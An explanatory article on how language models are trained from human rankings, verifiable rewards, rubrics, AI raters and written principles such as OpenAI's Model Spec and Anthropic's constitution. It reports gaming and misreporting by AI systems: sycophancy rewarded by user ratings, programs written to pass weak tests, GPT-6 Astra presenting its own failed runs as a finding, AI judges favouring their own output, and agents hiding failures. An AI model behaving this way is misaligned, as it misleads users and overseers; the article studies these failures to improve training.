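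Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving some users the new model and others the old one, and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

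An A/B test compares whole models on real requests, so it avoids judging a policy from a few chosen prompts. But it can still repeat a bias in the training signal. The update had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and the test used ratings as one measure of success. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will tend to get higher ratings in both training and testing.

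When feedback is collected also matters. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy an encouraging answer today and regret acting on it next month, but an A/B test that ends before then will record only the enjoyment.

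### When people judge by a different standard

Sometimes the raters are right but the training formula models their preferences incorrectly. When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual formula assumes they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

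*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If nothing happens by chance,

regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end).

The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a difference of 4, the logistic formula predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip. In the paper's experiment with a simple grid game, regret also predicted real people's choices better than total reward did. The policies that resulted from using regret also tended to match people's preferences better.

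A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when training treats such judgements as statements about reward. In the example, comparisons of two-step clips show only that a step towards the goal is worth 2 points more than a step away. A reward model could fit these comparisons by giving 3 points for a step towards the goal and 1 for a step away. An agent that maximises its total reward would then never reach the goal, because it can keep earning points by wandering.

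This problem doesn't arise when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt and the exchange ends there. Both answers start from the same point and nothing follows either one, so regret and total reward predict the same choices. Their predictions can differ if the answer is one turn in a longer conversation, or if raters judge an agent's unfinished work.

Researchers have also tried to change how raters judge instead of changing the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to judge by the standard that training assumes. This could make the data easier to interpret, but the team training the model then has to be sure it has chosen the right standard.

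### The case for trusting rankings

Training on human rankings has made language models far more helpful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites raters' preference for the smallest InstructGPT model over the much larger GPT-3 as evidence that much of language models' usefulness comes from this training as well as from scale. That preference is hard to explain by persuasion alone, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked, and a reader can usually see that at once.

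People can also judge many things they couldn't produce, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A traveller can tell whether an itinerary fits their dates, and a programmer can run code faster than they can write it.

This advantage depends on how much checking people do. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark averaged 34. Judging a program with 2.4 tests is much easier than writing the program, but much less reliable than judging it with 34.

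Several of the failures also had little to do with the ranking format. In the GPT-4o update, users gave thumbs-up ratings to answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and these ratings had the same weakness. In *RLHS*, comparisons produced a much better assistant once the simulated customer knew whether the product was suitable. A team that finds a gap between preference and intention may therefore gain more by informing its raters better than by replacing rankings with scores.

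### How to test for the gap

The most direct test is to ask people to rank outputs, tell them the relevant facts, and ask them to rank the same outputs again. The facts might be that a quotation was invented, that a program failed on larger inputs, or that an agent had hidden an error. Some people will change their minds just because they have looked twice, so a second group should rank again without new information. The difference in how much the two groups change their rankings shows how much the facts matter.

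A team should run this test on the model both before and after training. If people reverse 10% of their choices each time, the raters are missing things, but training hasn't made the problem worse. If the figure rises from 10% to 30%, training has probably taught the model to produce output that pleases people only until they know more.

For agents, one group of raters can judge the summary or log a user would normally see while another judges the full record. The team can also plant a failure, such as a missing file or a broken link, and check whether the agent reports it. If raters who see only the summary or log prefer runs where the agent doesn't report the failure, their rankings reward the agent for hiding it.

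Having experts re-judge answers works for tasks where the user can see everything but may miss an error. The experts need more time than the original raters and shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers. The main figure to compare is how often ordinary raters approve answers the experts consider wrong.

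This doesn't have to be expensive. By a standard statistical rule, about 400 wrong answers from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 40% to 50%. Ordinary raters could judge these in 40 hours, at three minutes per answer. Detecting a rise as large as those in Wen and colleagues' reading tests would take only about 70 wrong answers from each model. Experts would also have to find the wrong answers, which would probably cost more than the rating if the model is usually right.

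When an answer leads to a decision, the team can record what happens afterwards, such as whether customers return the product, whether the code still works a month later, or whether the user comes back with the same problem. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so the team should compare averages over many cases rather than judge each answer by its own result.

Questions of taste and personal advice may have no correct answer or clear outcome. For these, the team can ask the same people a few weeks later whether they are glad they followed the advice. It can also test directly for known biases. To measure sycophancy, for example, it can ask the model factual questions with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, then count how often the suggestion changes the answer.

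The team also has to decide in advance what to do if the tests disagree. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good. Any measure a team uses this way should stay out of the training reward, because a model trained to score well on it could pass the test without giving people what they want.

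## Signals that training adds to rankings

Better-informed raters give better rankings, but a ranking still records only an order. Developers therefore also train on automatic checks, rubrics, written principles and judgements by AI models.

### Automatic checks

A program can check some outputs without a rater. It can run code against tests, compare an exam answer with the answer key, or verify every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

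Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the check. The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. All six failures get the same reward because none of them works. If a rater had ranked all eight attempts instead, training on the resulting pairs would also have favoured the best-looking failure over the other five.

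Pass rates can also be added up across prompts, which solves part of the problem that rankings record only order. For example, backtracking that corrects one answer in ten can lose most comparisons, but it raises the average reward by 0.1 when the reward comes from checking the final answer.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues credited verifiable rewards with the greatest advances in reasoning, tool use and agentic behaviour. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Training with verifiable rewards is a likely reason, but the test didn't isolate it from other causes, such as the large amount of code that models learn from.

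A check gives no guidance when every attempt fails, because all eight rewards are 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A ranking would still identify the most promising attempt. Checks can also be incomplete. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests but were often wrong. A proof checker is much stricter, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to make sure that the statement matches what they meant.

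The reward of 1 doesn't measure how much a success matters, either. Fixing a hospital's dosage calculator and solving a practice exercise both earn 1 unless the developer weights them differently. Many tasks also have no adequate automatic check. Zhao and colleagues name in-depth research, trip planning and creative writing as tasks that need human feedback. A program can confirm that an itinerary fits the budget, but not that the traveller will enjoy it.

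### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into separate items and gives each a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which extends the method to subjects such as medicine, where an answer can be good in some respects and bad in others. In the simplest version, a judge model decides which items a response meets, and

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all the items.

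Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point each for five lesser qualities, such as plain language. A response with only the emergency advice and a response with only the five lesser qualities both score 50%. If the rubric's author raises the weight of the emergency advice to 20 points, the first response scores 80% and the second 20%.

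A rubric indicates how much better one response is than another, which a ranking does not, but the amount depends on weights that someone chose. It is not measured, as it is when researchers ask people what they would pay for a better response. Dividing the score by the total weight also gives every prompt the same maximum score, so developers who want a medical prompt to count for more than a trivial one have to weight the prompts as well as the rubric items.

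Judge models can apply rubrics fairly well. Liu and colleagues compared their Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models with two LMUnit models, which grade responses against rubric items. On RewardBench 2, the better LMUnit model scored 82.1% and the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained only on comparisons, scored 84.1%. The LMUnit model, which had about nine times as many parameters, did better on factual accuracy (87.2% to 84.6%) and on questions with several good answers (90.1% to 81.2%). These scores measure how well each model judges responses, so they don't show which would train the better assistant.

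The research institute RAND tested automatic rubric graders on open-ended tasks and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader matched or beat a small pilot group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. An error of 25 points could easily reverse the order of two responses that differ by 10 points, and a policy trained against the grader would learn to exploit any consistent error.

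A high score can also hide a fatal fault. The two leading models in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues describe a 65% score as a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. The models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it tested. An experiment with that mistake can still earn marks for its design, code and presentation.

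Epoch used its rubrics to evaluate models, not to train them. A team that trains on a rubric could make some items compulsory, so that a response that fails any of them scores 0 overall.

### AI raters and human–AI curation

An AI rater reads two responses and picks one, as a person would. Its choice still doesn't show how much better that response is, but AI raters can provide much more feedback than people. A model can judge each new response during training, which would take people years.

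Whether the extra judgements are any good depends on what guides them. Liu and colleagues used people's labels to guide models' labels in a loop:

1. People label a small "gold" set of pairs, and language models label a larger "silver" set. A reward model trains on the silver set.
2. The researchers test the reward model on the gold set and search for new pairs that resemble its mistakes. Each wrong prediction brings in eight similar pairs. A correct prediction made with 70% confidence brings in three, and one made with 95% confidence brings in one.
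3. Several language models judge the new pairs after seeing up to eight similar pairs with human labels. The researchers combine repeated answers from each model, then combine the models.

After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues moved on to tens of millions of public pairs without further human labelling. They trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the loop. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the main model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the public labels were backwards, though the researchers did not check the discarded pool further.

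They also had different combinations of people and models relabel the gold set and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

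The combined methods did best, but the comparison favours them. The people who made the gold labels could use search engines and language models, so the 81% is how often people without language models agreed with people who had them. The examples in the last row also came from the gold set. The figures therefore measure how well each method reproduces the project's own gold labels. Those labels are probably close to the truth on objective questions, because the annotators had to look facts up and have code run, but subjective questions may have no true answer.

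The effect on reward models is better evidence that people are still needed. With the same initial data, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, raters helped far more when they had the means to check an answer. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, they raised the score by 0.4 points. With a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1, and with search engines and language models as well, it was 3.2. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain is uncertain, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference.

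Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total of roughly 100,000 labels is less than half a per cent of the 26 million pairs used for training. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000.

This procedure is much less suitable for learning what different people want. Language models drafted the criteria for each pair, and annotators followed those criteria instead of their own taste. The team prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which annotators couldn't decide. Over 95% of the data is in English. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may not capture minority preferences, and that a single reward model may favour some kinds of response over others.

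AI raters can also favour their own work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model with this bias rates responses from a policy built from the same model, training will reinforce what the policy already does, and the reward will rise without any improvement a person would notice.

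A model acting as a judge may choose its own answer because it is biased towards itself, because the answer is better, or because the question is too hard for it to judge. A team can separate these explanations by using questions with known answers. The judge first compares a right answer with its own wrong one, then with another model's wrong one. If it picks the wrong answer equally often both times, the problem is its ability. If it picks its own wrong answer more often, it favours itself. Using several judges, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one model's habits but can't remove a preference that all the models share.

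### Written principles

Developers can also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

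Principles can supply the reason for a choice, which a ranking leaves out. If raters prefer a refusal to an answer about making a bomb, their ranking doesn't show whether they objected to the danger or to the tone. Under the Spec, safety boundaries override a user's request, but a request for a comic insult generally overrides a weaker default against abuse. A model that has learned these priorities can apply them to requests that raters never saw.

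The Spec also contains examples that closely resemble preference data. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response begins the plan, and the rejected one starts by questioning the ethics of the business. A ranking could record the same choice, but the Spec connects it to the principle that the assistant should respect intellectual freedom and not moralise.

Companies disclose only part of how they use these documents in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation and as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI leaves out the exact training recipe because it may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The company mentions deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers, and says this helps but isn't a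 complete solution.

In its earlier version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic first trained a model to criticise and revise its own responses using a list of principles. An AI rater then used the principles to choose the less harmful of the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning trained the model on those choices. People supplied no data on harmlessness. Anthropic reported that the resulting model was more helpful and less harmful than one trained with RLHF.

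The constitution of January 2026 has a larger role. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic uses it at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to write training material, including conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. Rankings therefore remain part of training, but a model can produce them by applying principles that people wrote. In separate experiments, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on AI-written documents, including fictional stories and direct descriptions of who Claude is, before training it on chat transcripts.

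The best recent evidence that models follow such documents comes from the companies. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's requirements as possible, and reported broad improvement across successive models. Some of the improvement arises because the test holds older models to newer rules, though OpenAI considers this effect small. The results don't show how much the written principles contributed, since the models also differed in size, data and other training.

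A model may also fail to learn a principle written in a document. OpenAI says this can happen because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches something inconsistent with it, or misses rare situations. A model may also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI published the first Spec in 2024, before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company's current models do not fully reflect the October 2026 version either, and it is exploring new training methods.

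Hard cases are another weakness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Spec with the old one and objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is difficult. Two people can both accept "minimise harm" and "respect the user's choices" and still disagree about how to answer a request for advice on an extreme diet. Someone has to decide what the words mean in that case, and comparing possible answers is one practical way to do it.

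Written principles also express the intentions of whoever writes them. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to its principles and considers public feedback, but the company approves the final text. Anthropic applies its constitution to its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### What developers disclose about human comparisons

Older reports, such as those on InstructGPT and Llama 2, gave detailed figures for human comparisons. The Skywork-Reward-V2 report still gives figures for its annotators, costs and stages, but it describes a set of reward models, not a leading assistant.

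The accounts of the Model Spec and the constitution are less specific. OpenAI says different behaviours, such as following instructions, staying within safety limits and expressing uncertainty, often need different techniques, but it doesn't say which of them depend on human comparisons. Anthropic says Claude produces rankings, but not how many comparisons people still make or which source takes priority when people and Claude disagree. Neither account shows whether human rankings are now most of the preference data, a small sample for calibrating AI raters, or only a final test.

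OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation. By March 2026, OpenAI's models were learning to do this through reinforcement learning and no longer needed the advice. This suggests that when a task has a reliable check, training can find good methods that nobody has to rank or write down. Tastes and value judgements have no such check, so people still have to express them in some form.

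The table matches kinds of task to the signals that suit them, given these strengths and failures.

| Kind of task | Most suitable signal | What people still have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, calculations and code with thorough tests | Automatic checks | A correct statement of the problem, good tests, and judgements of readability |
| Expert work with known requirements, such as medical answers or research reports | Rubrics, with compulsory items for serious errors | The items, their weights, and expert checks of the grader |
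| Factual questions in large numbers | AI raters with search tools and human-labelled examples | A carefully checked sample and regular audits |
| Tone, humour, design and creative writing | Human rankings, with the strength of preference where prompts conflict | The choices themselves, from people like the intended users |
| Refusals and conflicts between instructions | Written principles, with comparisons for hard cases | A decision about whose intentions count |
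| Advice and agents' work whose effects appear later | Outcomes, and rankings by people who know the outcome | Follow-up after the decision |
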